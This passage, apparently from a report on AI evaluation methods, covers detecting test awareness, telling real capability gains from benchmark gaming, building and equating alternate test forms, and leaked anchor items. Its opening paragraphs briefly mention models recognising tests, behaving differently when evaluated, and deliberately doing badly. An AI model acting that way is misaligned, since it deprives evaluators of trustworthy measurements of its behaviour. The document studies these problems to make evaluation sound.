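It is less clear how much recognition changes what models do. When Nayan and colleagues told models that a grader would assess the response, compliance with harmful requests fell by about 5 percentage points on average. Telling models that the situation was real had a similar effect, so they were not simply behaving better under test. Models' ability to detect tests was also only weakly related to most of the behaviour changes the researchers measured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)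 cites a finding that reasoning models' mentions of being tested have little effect on their behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

A new form in the same format will be about as easy to recognize as the old one. How much that matters depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A patient taking the Benton test always knows it is a test, and the clinician is happy for the patient to try hard, because the aim is to find out how well the patient can remember. Recognizing the test also does little harm when the evaluator is measuring a model's ability, unless the model deliberately does badly or exploits a weakness in the test. It is a bigger problem when the evaluator wants to know how a model usually behaves, because the model may behave differently when tested.

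### Better ability or only a better score?

Preparation that makes a model better at arithmetic is real learning, unlike preparation that only makes it better at a test of arithmetic, and it would be odd to correct for real learning. Developers and their critics disagree about which kind they are looking at, and a higher score on the test doesn't show which it is, because both kinds raise it.

Arena holds that any sizeable rise in its scores must come from a better model. Singh and colleagues think that developers can also raise scores by learning to suit Arena's voters. To test this, they trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of Arena data and compared their answers with those of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

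| Share of Arena data in the training | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests from Arena users. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena because scores on MMLU did not rise. Arena objected that an AI model, rather than people, had judged the answers on ArenaHard. The comparison with MMLU is also weak evidence, because a model could become much more helpful without learning more facts for a multiple-choice test. A better check would be to collect requests from people who do not use Arena and have other people judge the answers.

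Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment with formats is more convincing because the questions stayed the same. Newer models did better on ARC under only one of the two scoring methods, but they should have done better under both if they had known more science. In general, an improvement in ability should remain when the format changes and show up in other tests of the same ability and in actual work. If models have only become better at taking the test, their gains should shrink as the task becomes less like it.

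The same reasoning applies to coaching. Learning to rule out unlikely options helps a student on any multiple-choice exam but not with written answers, whereas learning algebra helps with both. Strategies that people pick up by themselves can be harder to classify. A patient who has learned to name the shapes on the Benton cards might use the same trick to remember a road sign, so the skill is useful to them. But it makes it harder for a clinician to tell whether a brain injury is healing, because the score can rise while the underlying memory stays the same.

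## How can equivalent sets of AI test items be made?

The safest way to make equivalent forms is to write one large pool of items and divide it at random. If the pool is small, it helps to pair items of similar difficulty first. Once the pool runs out, an evaluator has to generate new items with a program or repeat the procedure that produced the old ones, and the new form may be harder than intended. In the best-known case, image classifiers scored about 12 percentage points lower on a new set of photographs, mostly because the new photographs were harder to recognize.

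### Dividing one pool at random

When every item has the same chance of ending up in each form, the forms can differ in difficulty only by luck. How much luck matters depends on the number of items. Suppose a model can solve 70 per cent of a pool, and an evaluator divides the pool into two forms of n items each. The standard error of the difference between the model's two scores is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

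That is about 0.6 percentage points if each form has 10,000 items, 2.9 points with 500, and 9.2 points with 50. With ten items, as in a Benton form, it is 20 points, so random division would be useless for a test that short.

In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided 20,000 multiple-choice questions into a public half and a hidden half. They balanced the halves by subject and by difficulty, which the model GPT-4o had rated from 0 to 9. Models' scores on the two halves differed by about a point at most, roughly what chance would produce with forms this long. Keeping one half hidden also helps detect later leakage, because a future model that scores much higher on the public half than on the hidden one probably had the public questions in its training data.

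This comparison cannot detect questions that leaked before the pool was divided. Zhao and colleagues collected their questions from public websites, so models may have trained on the originals of both halves. The researchers reworded the questions, shuffled the options and often replaced one option with "None of the other choices", but training on a question can also help a model answer a paraphrase of it. To rule this out, an evaluator has to write the whole pool from scratch and pay for every form in advance. Ten forms of 500 items each require writing 5,000 items before the first test, and if models improve quickly, the last few forms may be too easy by the time anyone uses them.

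### Matching items on difficulty and discrimination

Pairing similar items before dividing them between forms reduces the chance that the forms will differ. The psychologist Harold Gulliksen described a way to do this in 1950. As *Parallel test construction using classical item parameters* (1996) explains, the test maker plots each item on a graph, with its difficulty on one axis and its correlation with the total score on the other. The test maker then pairs items that lie close together and randomly assigns one item from each pair to each form.

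Item response theory defines these two properties more exactly. It gives the chance that a particular test-taker will answer a particular item correctly. In the two-parameter version, the chance is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, P is 0.5. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. If a is close to 0, strong and weak test-takers have almost the same chance of success. The Rasch model, which Steck used for the Benton designs, is the special case in which all items have the same discrimination.

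Four invented items show why both properties matter. On this scale, average ability is 0, the weak model is one standard deviation below average, and the strong model is one standard deviation above it.

| Item | b | a | Weak model (θ = −1) | Average model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 35% | 48% | 60% |
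| D | 0.2 | 2.0 | 8% | 40% | 83% |

Going by difficulty alone, a test maker would pair A with B and C with D, since their difficulties are identical. A coin toss within each pair could then put A and C in one form and B and D in the other. Matching on both properties pairs A with C and B with D instead. Their difficulties differ slightly, but the coin can no longer put both high-discrimination items in the same form. It might, for instance, put A and D together and B and C together. These are the average numbers of items that each model would solve:

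| Form | Weak model | Average model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| B and D | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.71 |
| A and D | 0.46 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| B and C | 0.47 | 0.98 | 1.48 |

If models took the form with A and C and then the form with B and D, the strong model would seem to improve a good deal and the weak one to get much worse, although neither had changed. Each model scores nearly the same on both forms from the second pairing. In a long test, the coin tosses would even out most such imbalances, but not if one form's items consistently had higher discrimination, as might happen if different people wrote the two forms' items.

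If two items have the same a and b, each test-taker has the same chance of success on both. If the formula is right, forms built entirely from such pairs are strictly parallel.

Computers can do the pairing for long tests. Van der Linden and Boekkooi-Timminga (1986), in *A zero-one programming approach to Gulliksen's matched random subtests method*, restated Gulliksen's method as an optimization problem that existing software could solve. Newer programs can also fix how many items a form takes from each subject and each range of difficulty. *Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems* (2026) describes a pool that allows about 10⁶⁸ forms under such limits. But nearly all of those forms share items, so the size of the pool still limits how many forms can have no items in common.

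### Estimating difficulty from models' answers

To match items in this way, a test maker has to estimate a and b from the answers of earlier test-takers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) did this using the published results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. The results for each benchmark form a table with a row for every model and a column for every item, where 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. The researchers then used a statistical program to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best account for the ones and zeros. An item that only the strongest models solved gets a high b, and an item that weak models solved about as often as strong ones gets an a close to 0.

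Low discrimination often indicates a faulty item. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination items had the wrong answer marked as correct. When they used a rule favouring high discrimination to choose 100 MMLU questions for a model, an item with a known labelling error appeared about once in 100 tests, compared with 0.75 times per test when they chose at random. An evaluator who plans to divide a pool at random can therefore still use discrimination estimates to remove bad items first.

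Hofmann and colleagues choose items during the test instead of building fixed forms. A model gets a harder item after a correct answer and an easier one after a mistake, which measures ability precisely with few items. This method is less suitable for a secret battery because a few items would be much more likely to leak than the rest. Every test starts with the same item, and models of similar ability then see many of the same items.

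Makers of human tests usually have far more test-takers to work with than makers of AI tests. Van der Linden and Boekkooi-Timminga took their item statistics from 5,418 people, which they considered enough to keep chance from distorting the pairing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) had 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which they believe is the largest analysis of this kind on AI safety tests. To check their estimates, they split the models into two halves and analysed each separately. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28 and 38 per cent of it, respectively, in the other half. These figures rose to 68 and 76 per cent when the researchers added the assumption that extreme values are unlikely.

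Difficulty estimates seem to be more dependable than discrimination estimates. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares ways of choosing a small set of items that ranks models in the same order as a full benchmark. Using discrimination as well as difficulty to choose the items lowered the correlation between the two rankings by about 0.02 on an arithmetic benchmark and about 0.1 on MMLU. An evaluator with few models should probably match items closely on difficulty and only roughly on discrimination.

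Even 192 models provide less information than 192 unrelated people would, because models from the same developer, such as versions of Llama, often share training data and methods and so tend to fail on the same items. The usual margins of error can also be too narrow. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that margins calculated with fixed item estimates leave out the uncertainty in those estimates.

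There is some evidence that difficulty estimates are stable, but it is weak. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 items from the answers of 35 models, then added five models and found almost exactly the same order of difficulty. Because 35 of the 40 models in the second estimate were also in the first, the order could hardly have changed much. A harder test would compare estimates from two separate groups of models, such as models from two different years.

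New models also make the estimates out of date. Hofmann and colleagues note that items which none of the original models solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. One of them might be slightly too hard for those models, while another might have no correct answer at all. An evaluator could pair the two, and the next model would solve only the first. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly. For a secret test, this is risky, because the items could leak each time the evaluator gives them to another model.

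### Generating items with a program

A program can generate as many new items as needed. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K arithmetic problems into templates, with blanks for details such as names and numbers. A model's score typically varied by about two to four points from one generated set to another.

*GSM-Symbolic* also reported some large drops. The model gemma-7b solved 50 per cent of the original problems but only 25.6 per cent of the generated ones, which might suggest that it had memorized the originals. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test and found scores of 48.0 and 47.7 per cent respectively. *GSM-Symbolic* gives the same score and margin on the generated problems for gemma-7b and for a version of it with further training, so somebody may have entered one result for both.

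In the repeated test, 15 models still scored lower on the generated problems, by between 0.2 and 20.3 points. Memorization could explain part of this, but so could harder arithmetic, since the same template can produce a problem about the price of 7 pens at 8 cents or 67 pens at 48 cents.

Test makers can measure how hard a template is instead of guessing. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, wrote programs for 15 kinds of puzzle, ten in both English and Korean and five in Korean only. They adjusted each program until one model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved about 75 per cent of the easy puzzles, 50 per cent of the medium ones and 25 per cent of the hard ones, within 10 percentage points. For Sudoku, they mainly changed how many cells were filled in. With 41, 38 and 33 cells filled in, the model solved 81, 52 and 23 per cent of the English puzzles.

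Seven of the 15 kinds of puzzle became harder without consistently becoming larger. In one, the model reads a conversation and works out the Korean term for a relative. The easy puzzles have a chain of four or five relations and the hard ones only two or three, but accuracy was 77 per cent on the easy puzzles and 31 per cent on the hard ones. The hard conversations also contain 112 irrelevant remarks instead of 15. A test maker who judged difficulty by the length of the chain would have rated the easy puzzles as harder.

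New puzzles from the same program are in effect a new form. To check whether the difficulty stayed the same, Choi and colleagues generated 50 new puzzles at each level for eight of the 25 combinations of puzzle and language. Gemini's accuracy was within the intended range in 20 of the 24 new sets and outside it by at most 7 points in the other four. This is encouraging, but with 50 puzzles the standard error of a score near 50 per cent is about 7 points, so the check could easily have missed a difference of five points.

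A larger problem appears when a different model takes the test. Choi and colleagues readjusted four of the programs for two other models, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and gave the resulting puzzles to all three. In the ciphers, a model has to decode a piece of text by following stated rules. These are the results for the medium level:

| Puzzles | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
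|---|---|---|---|
| English ciphers adjusted for Qwen | 80% | 55% | 91% |
| English ciphers adjusted for DeepSeek | 11% | 15% | 55% |
| Korean ciphers adjusted for DeepSeek | 95% | 18% | 60% |

Both sets of English ciphers are of medium difficulty for the model they were meant for. But Gemini's score would fall from 80 to 11 per cent if an evaluator used them as alternate forms. The order of difficulty was more consistent across models than the exact level. In seven of the eight readjusted sets, all three models scored highest on the easy puzzles and lowest on the hard ones.

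The cipher results also conflict with the simplest form of item response theory, which gives each model a single ability, θ. Under that theory, the model with the higher θ is more likely to succeed on every item with a positive discrimination. But DeepSeek did far better than Gemini on one set of ciphers and far worse on another. An evaluator should therefore estimate difficulty separately for each kind of task and match items only within a kind.

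A model that trains on some items from a template may also learn the method that solves them all, and so do better even on items that haven't been generated yet. Choi and colleagues published their programs, so a developer can generate as many practice puzzles as it likes. Some of the programs also use fixed lists. The answers to the medium and hard Korean ciphers come from lists of 306 and 291 nouns, so a model that had learned the lists could decode a syllable or two and guess the rest. Generating a new set would not help, because its answers would come from the same lists. An evaluator can keep the program secret and use different templates and word lists for each form, but then has to check again that the forms are equally hard.

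### Testing whether two forms are equivalent

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains that a non-significant result means only that there is no good evidence of a difference, so it isn't evidence that two forms of a test are equal. Suppose a model solves 30 of the 50 items on one form and 25 of the 50 on another. The difference of 10 percentage points is not statistically significant, but the results are compatible with the second form being anything from 9 points easier to 29 points harder.

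In an equivalence test, the evaluator assumes that the forms differ by at least a chosen margin and checks whether the results rule this out. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a common version called two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference is below the margin's upper limit, and the other tests whether it is above the lower limit. The forms count as equivalent only if both tests are statistically significant. At the usual 5 per cent level, this means that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin.

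Choi and colleagues used this method to compare the English and Korean versions of eight kinds of puzzle, with 2,400 puzzles in each language and a margin of 10 percentage points. They left out three models that could solve hardly any of the puzzles. For the other 12, the English score minus the Korean score ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, and all 12 passed the test.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest gap, with 49.5 per cent in English and 44.5 per cent in Korean. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the 90 per cent interval runs from 2.6 to 7.4 points. The interval lies within the margin of 10 points, so the versions are equivalent by this test. It also excludes zero, so the Korean puzzles were somewhat harder for this model. Both results can hold because equivalence means only that the difference is smaller than the margin.

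The choice of margin can therefore decide whether two sets count as equivalent. Choi and colleagues chose 10 points to match the width of their difficulty ranges. That is reasonable for comparing languages, but too wide for an evaluator who wants to know whether a new version of a model has improved by three points. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* called four versions of a test for people parallel because their average response times differed by less than 0.6 standard deviations. By that standard, Forms C and D of the Benton test would also count as parallel, since they differ by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Lakens recommends choosing the margin in advance, based on the smallest difference that would matter.

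### Repeating the original recipe

If the original pool has run out, a test maker can write new items by following the original procedure, as the makers of GSM1k did. The most closely studied attempt involved ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same photographs for almost ten years, and many suspected that the classifiers had become good at those photographs in particular.

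In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet. Like ImageNet's creators, they took photographs from the website Flickr, choosing ones uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They then paid online workers to look at 48 photographs at a time and select those that showed a particular thing, such as a goldfish. The share of workers who select a photograph is its selection frequency, and a high one usually means the photograph is easy to recognize. The researchers measured the selection frequencies of a sample of the old photographs, then chose 10,000 new photographs whose frequencies had a similar spread.

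Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, by 11.8 percentage points on average. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. When classifiers were allowed five guesses, the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

The newest classifiers lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than the older ones did, and the ranking hardly changed. Each additional point on the old photographs went with about 1.1 additional points on the new ones. If the classifiers had in effect memorized the old test, so that years of tuning had produced gains only on its photographs, the newest ones should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had raised all the old scores by the same amount, but they thought it more likely that the new photographs were harder.

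To see how much the choice of photographs mattered, the researchers made two more sets from the same pool. Accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original test when they used photographs that at least 70 per cent of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher when they used the photographs with the highest selection frequencies. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs, but accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on the selection rule.

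It was still unclear why the first set was so much harder. Its average selection frequency was 73 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the old photographs, so it should have been slightly easier, if anything. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the problem to the matching. The paper compares it to matching ordinary coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If someone tosses every ordinary coin ten times, about one in 1,024 will land heads each time and look just like a rigged coin. In the next ten tosses, that ordinary coin will land heads only about five times.

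For most photographs, Recht and colleagues had ratings from only about ten workers, so some of the many unclear photographs in the Flickr pool got high ratings by luck. High ratings were more likely to be accurate for the old photographs, which had already passed ImageNet's own selection. New photographs were therefore less clear on average than old ones with the same ratings. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old photographs and 80.7 per cent for the new.

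They estimated that this difference explained 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy in their analysis. The other 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) may come from further differences between the photographs or from tuning on the old test. The original data also support their explanation. When they repeated the matching with five ratings per photograph instead of ten, which made the results more subject to chance, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

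An evaluator who matches new questions to old ones can make the same mistake. Suppose models solve 70 per cent of the questions in the old pool on average, but only 40 per cent of the new candidates. The evaluator tries the new candidates on ten models and pairs those that seven models solve with old questions that seven models solved. Suppose also that the best way to allow for luck is to add ten answers to each question's results, at the average rate for its pool. The estimate is then (7 + 7) / 20, or 70 per cent, for an old question, but (4 + 7) / 20, or 55 per cent, for a new one. The new form would be 15 points harder, although the measured difficulties match exactly. With 100 models the gap would shrink to about three points, but evaluators rarely have that many suitable models.

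The evaluator can discover the problem by trying the chosen questions on models that were not used to choose them. The problem does not arise when both forms come from a single pool, because luck affects the items in both equally. Recht and colleagues point out that ImageNet's creators could have collected more photographs at the start, divided them at random and kept one half hidden for several years. As far as they knew, nobody had done this.

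## How can scores from different forms be compared?

Equating converts scores on one form to the scale of another to correct for a difference in difficulty. The simplest way to find the conversion is to give both forms to the same test-takers. This is easier with frozen models than with people, because a frozen model doesn't improve with practice. But equating corrects only for a difference in difficulty that the test-takers share, and the new items may still be unusually easy or hard for a particular model. A change in a model's score between two random 500-item forms therefore has a margin of error of about ±5.7 percentage points, compared with about ±2.5 if the model takes the same items again.

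### What equating requires

Alternate forms are older than the methods for adjusting their scores. During the First World War, the US Army used an intelligence test called the Army Alpha. According to the handbook chapter *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), the test's makers assigned items to forms at random, partly to prevent cheating. They then kept the forms that were similar enough in difficulty and treated the raw scores as interchangeable.

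Moses lists six requirements for a conversion to count as equating. Both forms should measure the same thing, under the same conditions, and with equal and high reliability. Test-takers of any ability should have no reason to prefer one form to the other. The conversion should be the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data. It should also work in reverse, so that if 74 on the new form becomes 77 on the old one, 77 on the old form becomes 74 on the new one. This rules out ordinary regression, because it pulls predictions towards the average whichever form's scores are being predicted. Moses describes these requirements as ideals that real forms rarely meet in full.

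For AI models, "the same conditions" covers the instructions, tools, limits on time and computation, and scoring method. If an evaluator gives a model more time on the new form, equating can't separate the effect of the extra time from a real improvement.

### Three ways to collect the data

One option is to have every test-taker take both forms. With people, the order has to be counterbalanced. Frozen reference models can take the forms in either order if the software around them stores nothing.

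Another option is to divide the test-takers into random groups and give each group one form. Nobody gains from practice, but the groups may differ in ability by chance, so the method needs many test-takers. Evaluators rarely have enough models. Suppose 20 models have scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, and ten take each form. The difference between the group averages has a standard error of 6.7 points, which would hide all but a large gap in difficulty. If all 20 models took both forms, and the gap varied between models with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error would be only 0.9 points.

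The third option is to use anchor items, which appear on both forms. Suppose one group takes the old form this year and another takes the new form next year. If the second group does better on the anchor items, it is probably more able, and the test maker can allow for that when comparing the forms. Moses gives a long-standing rule that the anchor should have at least 20 items or make up 20 per cent of the test. It should also resemble the whole test in content and average difficulty. An evaluator might need anchor items if a developer has withdrawn an old model and only its results on the old form remain.

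Anchor items have to appear more than once, which gives them more chances to leak. For high-security tests of people, *Common Persons Design in Score Equating* (2025) therefore recommends linking the forms through shared test-takers instead. The two main groups share no items, and a smaller group takes both forms. In an AI test, reference models can be the ones that take both forms.

### A worked example

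Mean equating adds the same number of points to every score on the new form:

equated score = x + (M_old − M_new)

Here x is a score on the new form, and M_old and M_new are the reference models' average scores on the two forms. Linear equating also allows for a difference in how widely the scores spread:

equated score = M_old + (SD_old / SD_new) × (x − M_new)

These are invented scores, in per cent, for five reference models that have taken both forms:

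| Reference model | Old form | New form | New score after mean equating | New score after linear equating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 30 | 36 | 39.8 |
| B | 48 | 43 | 49 | 50.7 |
| C | 62 | 53 | 59 | 59.2 |
| D | 69 | 67 | 73 | 70.9 |
| E | 80 | 77 | 83 | 79.4 |
| Average | 60 | 54 | 60 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 15.7 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 15.7 |

The new form is 6 points harder on average and spreads strong and weak models further apart. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 75 on the old form and its successor scores 74 on the new one. In raw scores, the successor is one point worse. Mean equating turns 74 into 80, a gain of 5 points. Linear equating gives 60 + 0.842 × 20, or 76.8, a gain of only 1.8.

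Five models are too few to settle which conversion is right. The average gap of 6 points has a 95 per cent margin of about ±4.8. The estimated slope is 0.842, but the data are compatible with slopes from about 0.65 to 1.10, and a slope of 1 would make linear equating the same as mean equating. The two methods agree at the reference models' average and differ more the further a score is from it, so it helps to choose reference models that are about as capable as the models under comparison. That may be impossible when the new model is stronger than any before it. If such a model scores 95 per cent on the new form, mean equating converts that to 101 per cent, which is above the maximum.

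### Methods that allow for a curve

Equipercentile equating avoids impossible scores by matching percentile ranks. If 80 per cent of test-takers score below 74 on the new form and 80 per cent score below 78 on the old one, a 74 on the new form is converted to 78. The correction can be large in the middle of the scale and small near the top. But the method needs many test-takers at every level, and a test of five models has only five ranks.

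Item response theory uses the answers to each item instead of total scores. Once a test maker has put the items from both forms on one scale of difficulty, any set of them can be used to estimate a model's ability. In the simplest case, all the items within a form are equally hard and have the same discrimination. A harder form then lowers every model's log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), by the same amount, where P is the share of items solved. The averages of 60 and 54 per cent in the example differ by 0.245 in log-odds. Adding 0.245 to a new model's log-odds on the harder form converts a score of 54 per cent to 60, 74 to 78.4, and 95 to 96.

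The test maker still has to put both forms on one scale. *IRT Equating using mirt*, an online guide, describes three ways to do this with shared items. The test maker can estimate each form separately and use the shared items to convert between the scales, hold the shared items at their old values while estimating the new ones, or estimate all the items together.

The weakness is again the small number of models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions modelled on six AI benchmarks. Some of the traditional estimation methods became impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unevenly spread.

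Item response scoring can work well when enough models are available. Hofmann and colleagues used their adaptive method to follow models during training. On MMLU, scores fluctuated less from one version of a model to the next than with random questions, even though the method used one-fiftieth as many. Most of that steadiness came from choosing suitable questions. The item response scoring mainly improved how well the results predicted models' rankings on other benchmarks.

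### Linking AI benchmarks

Several projects have recently put different AI benchmarks on one scale. Moses would call this linking, since equating applies only to forms of the same test.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It fits the two-parameter curve from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. Models that never took the same test can then be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The paper puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and finds that the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

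To check their capability estimates, Ho and colleagues compared them with time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The estimates accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

However, a single number leaves out differences between kinds of ability. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet. A new form that is too hard for every reference model would cause the same problem.

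In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) built a scale from scores on 148 benchmarks for 354 model configurations, although developers had reported only about a tenth of the possible scores. They then tested how well the scale predicted rankings on benchmarks they had left out. In their stricter comparison, the average correlation was 0.804 with ten selected benchmarks and 0.839 with the whole pool. A simpler method that fits a straight line to each benchmark reached 0.849. Using more data clearly improved the predictions, but fitting curves instead of straight lines may not have.

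The closest work to a rotating battery is *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), who simulated a collection of benchmarks that grows over time. Whenever they added a benchmark, they estimated the properties of its items while keeping those of the earlier anchor items fixed at their original values. Estimating everything again would have shifted the scale, so old and new results could not have been compared.

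With 100 anchor questions per benchmark, Habba and colleagues predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error stayed about the same as the collection grew. For a model with 70 per cent accuracy, the score on 100 random questions would differ from the full score by about 3.7 points on average. The errors were much larger when they chose the anchor questions with the highest discrimination instead of a varied set. On one of their two collections, they needed about 100 reference models for reliable results.

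Linking two forms through a handful of models is much less certain. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared two versions of METR's time horizon using the seven models that had results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.206, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a model that doubles its time horizon on the old version would multiply it by 2.3 on the new one. Someone who joined the two sets of results without adjusting them would see faster progress after the switch, even if the real pace hadn't changed.

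Costa also compared MMLU with a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models scored on both tests. The slope was 1.312 for raw percentages but 0.976 for log-odds, so the new test seemed to stretch the differences between models only when scores were expressed as percentages. Costa calculated that detecting a slope that is off by 10 per cent would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, though fewer could be enough if the evaluator chose models from across the whole range of scores.

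### When anchor items leak

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, puts scores from 64 benchmarks on a common scale. Its anchors include GSM8K and MMLU, which have both been public for years. Leakage matters more in an anchor than in other benchmarks because the anchor determines how to interpret all the other scores.

Suppose a new form has 400 new items and 100 anchor items from the old form. The previous model solved 60 per cent of both the anchor items and the old form's other items. Its successor is no more capable and solves 60 per cent of the new items, which are as hard as the old ones. But it solves 90 per cent of the anchor items because they have leaked.

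The leak raises the successor's raw score from 60 to 66 per cent, and equating makes the error much larger. The successor appears 30 points better than the previous model on the anchor items but solves only 60 per cent of the new items, so the evaluator concludes that the new items are 30 points harder than the old ones. Mean equating then adds 30 points to the successor's score on the new items, which brings its total to 90 per cent. Any other model that takes the form gets the same 30 points on those items, even if it never trained on a leaked question.

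The same thing happens in simulated tests of people. Jurich, DeMars and Goodman (2012), in *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating*, found that cheating raised the equated scores of the whole group that took the affected form, including those who had not cheated. Akın Arıkan and Cohen (2023), in *The Impact of Item Preknowledge on Scaling and Equating*, simulated a 40-item test in which between 5 and 60 per cent of test-takers knew two, six or all ten of the anchor items in advance. The errors in the equated scores grew with the number of leaked items and the number of people who knew them.

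If an evaluator links each form only to the one before, an error in one link carries over to every later form. Frozen reference models avoid this problem because they can take every form, which links each new form directly to the original. They also cannot learn items leaked after their training ended. The evaluator should run them on its own computers to keep the new form secret.

### What a new form costs in precision

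Even with perfect equating, using a new form makes a small improvement harder to detect. Moses notes that equating corrects for the fixed difference in difficulty between two forms but not for differences in how hard particular items are for particular test-takers. For example, a model may happen to have learned the facts behind several questions on one form but few on the other.

Suppose a model solves a share p of all the items an evaluator might use. The result on a single item, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70 per cent accuracy. Averaging over n items divides the variance by n, and comparing two independent forms doubles it, as with a pool divided at random. The 95 per cent margin on a change in score is

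1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.42 / 500) = 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points.

If both versions of a model take the same items, they will tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Let ρ be the correlation between their results on each item. The variance of the difference is now smaller by twice the covariance, which gives

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) / n)

With a correlation of 0.8, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.084 / 500), or 2.5 percentage points. This correlation means that about 42 of the 500 results differ between the two tests if accuracy stays at 70 per cent. About 21 go from right to wrong and 21 from wrong to right. The other 458 results cancel out, so only the 42 contribute to the margin.

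The evaluator would need five times as many items, 1 / (1 − 0.8), to get a margin of ±2.5 points from independent forms. Matching the forms item by item can recover some of the lost precision without lengthening the tests.

Running the test several times reduces the sampling noise in the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of items. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) point out that average accuracy accounts for neither the randomness in models' answers nor the differences between items.

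A hypothetical model shows how the two kinds of noise differ. On a 500-item form, it always solves 308 items, never solves 108, and solves each of the other 84 half the time, so its average accuracy is 70 per cent. If it takes the same form twice, about 42 items will have different results. All the noise in that comparison comes from the model's varying answers, so averaging ten runs each time cuts the margin of error from ±2.5 to ±0.8 percentage points.

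On a new form, most of the noise comes from the choice of items. The variance of one score is

(0.168 + 0.042 / k) / n

where k is the number of runs, 0.042 is the variance from the model's varying answers and 0.168 is the variance from the items. More runs shrink only the 0.042. The table gives the 95 per cent margins for this model, assuming that half of the variance from the items comes from difficulty that all models share. Matching or equating can remove that half, while the other half depends on the particular model.

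| Comparison | One run each time | Average of ten runs each time |
|---|---|---|
| Same 500 items | ±2.5 | ±0.8 |
| Two random forms of 500 items | ±5.7 | ±5.1 |
| Two random forms of 500, equated with five reference models | ±4.8 | ±4.0 |
| Two matched forms of 500 | ±4.4 | ±3.7 |
| Two random forms of 2,500 items | ±2.5 | ±2.3 |

Equating does slightly worse than matching because five reference models give an imperfect estimate of the difference in difficulty between forms. Ten runs on random forms cost ten times as much as one and narrow the margin by only about half a point, so an evaluator should usually spend extra money on more items first.

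These margins account only for chance. If leakage adds 4 points to the new version's score on the repeated form, the evaluator will on average report a gain of 4 points, give or take 2.5, for a model that hasn't improved. Two unpublished forms of 2,500 items would give the same margin without reusing any questions, but the evaluator would have to write 5,000 items to compare two versions of one model.

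## How would a rotating battery be run, and when would it fail?

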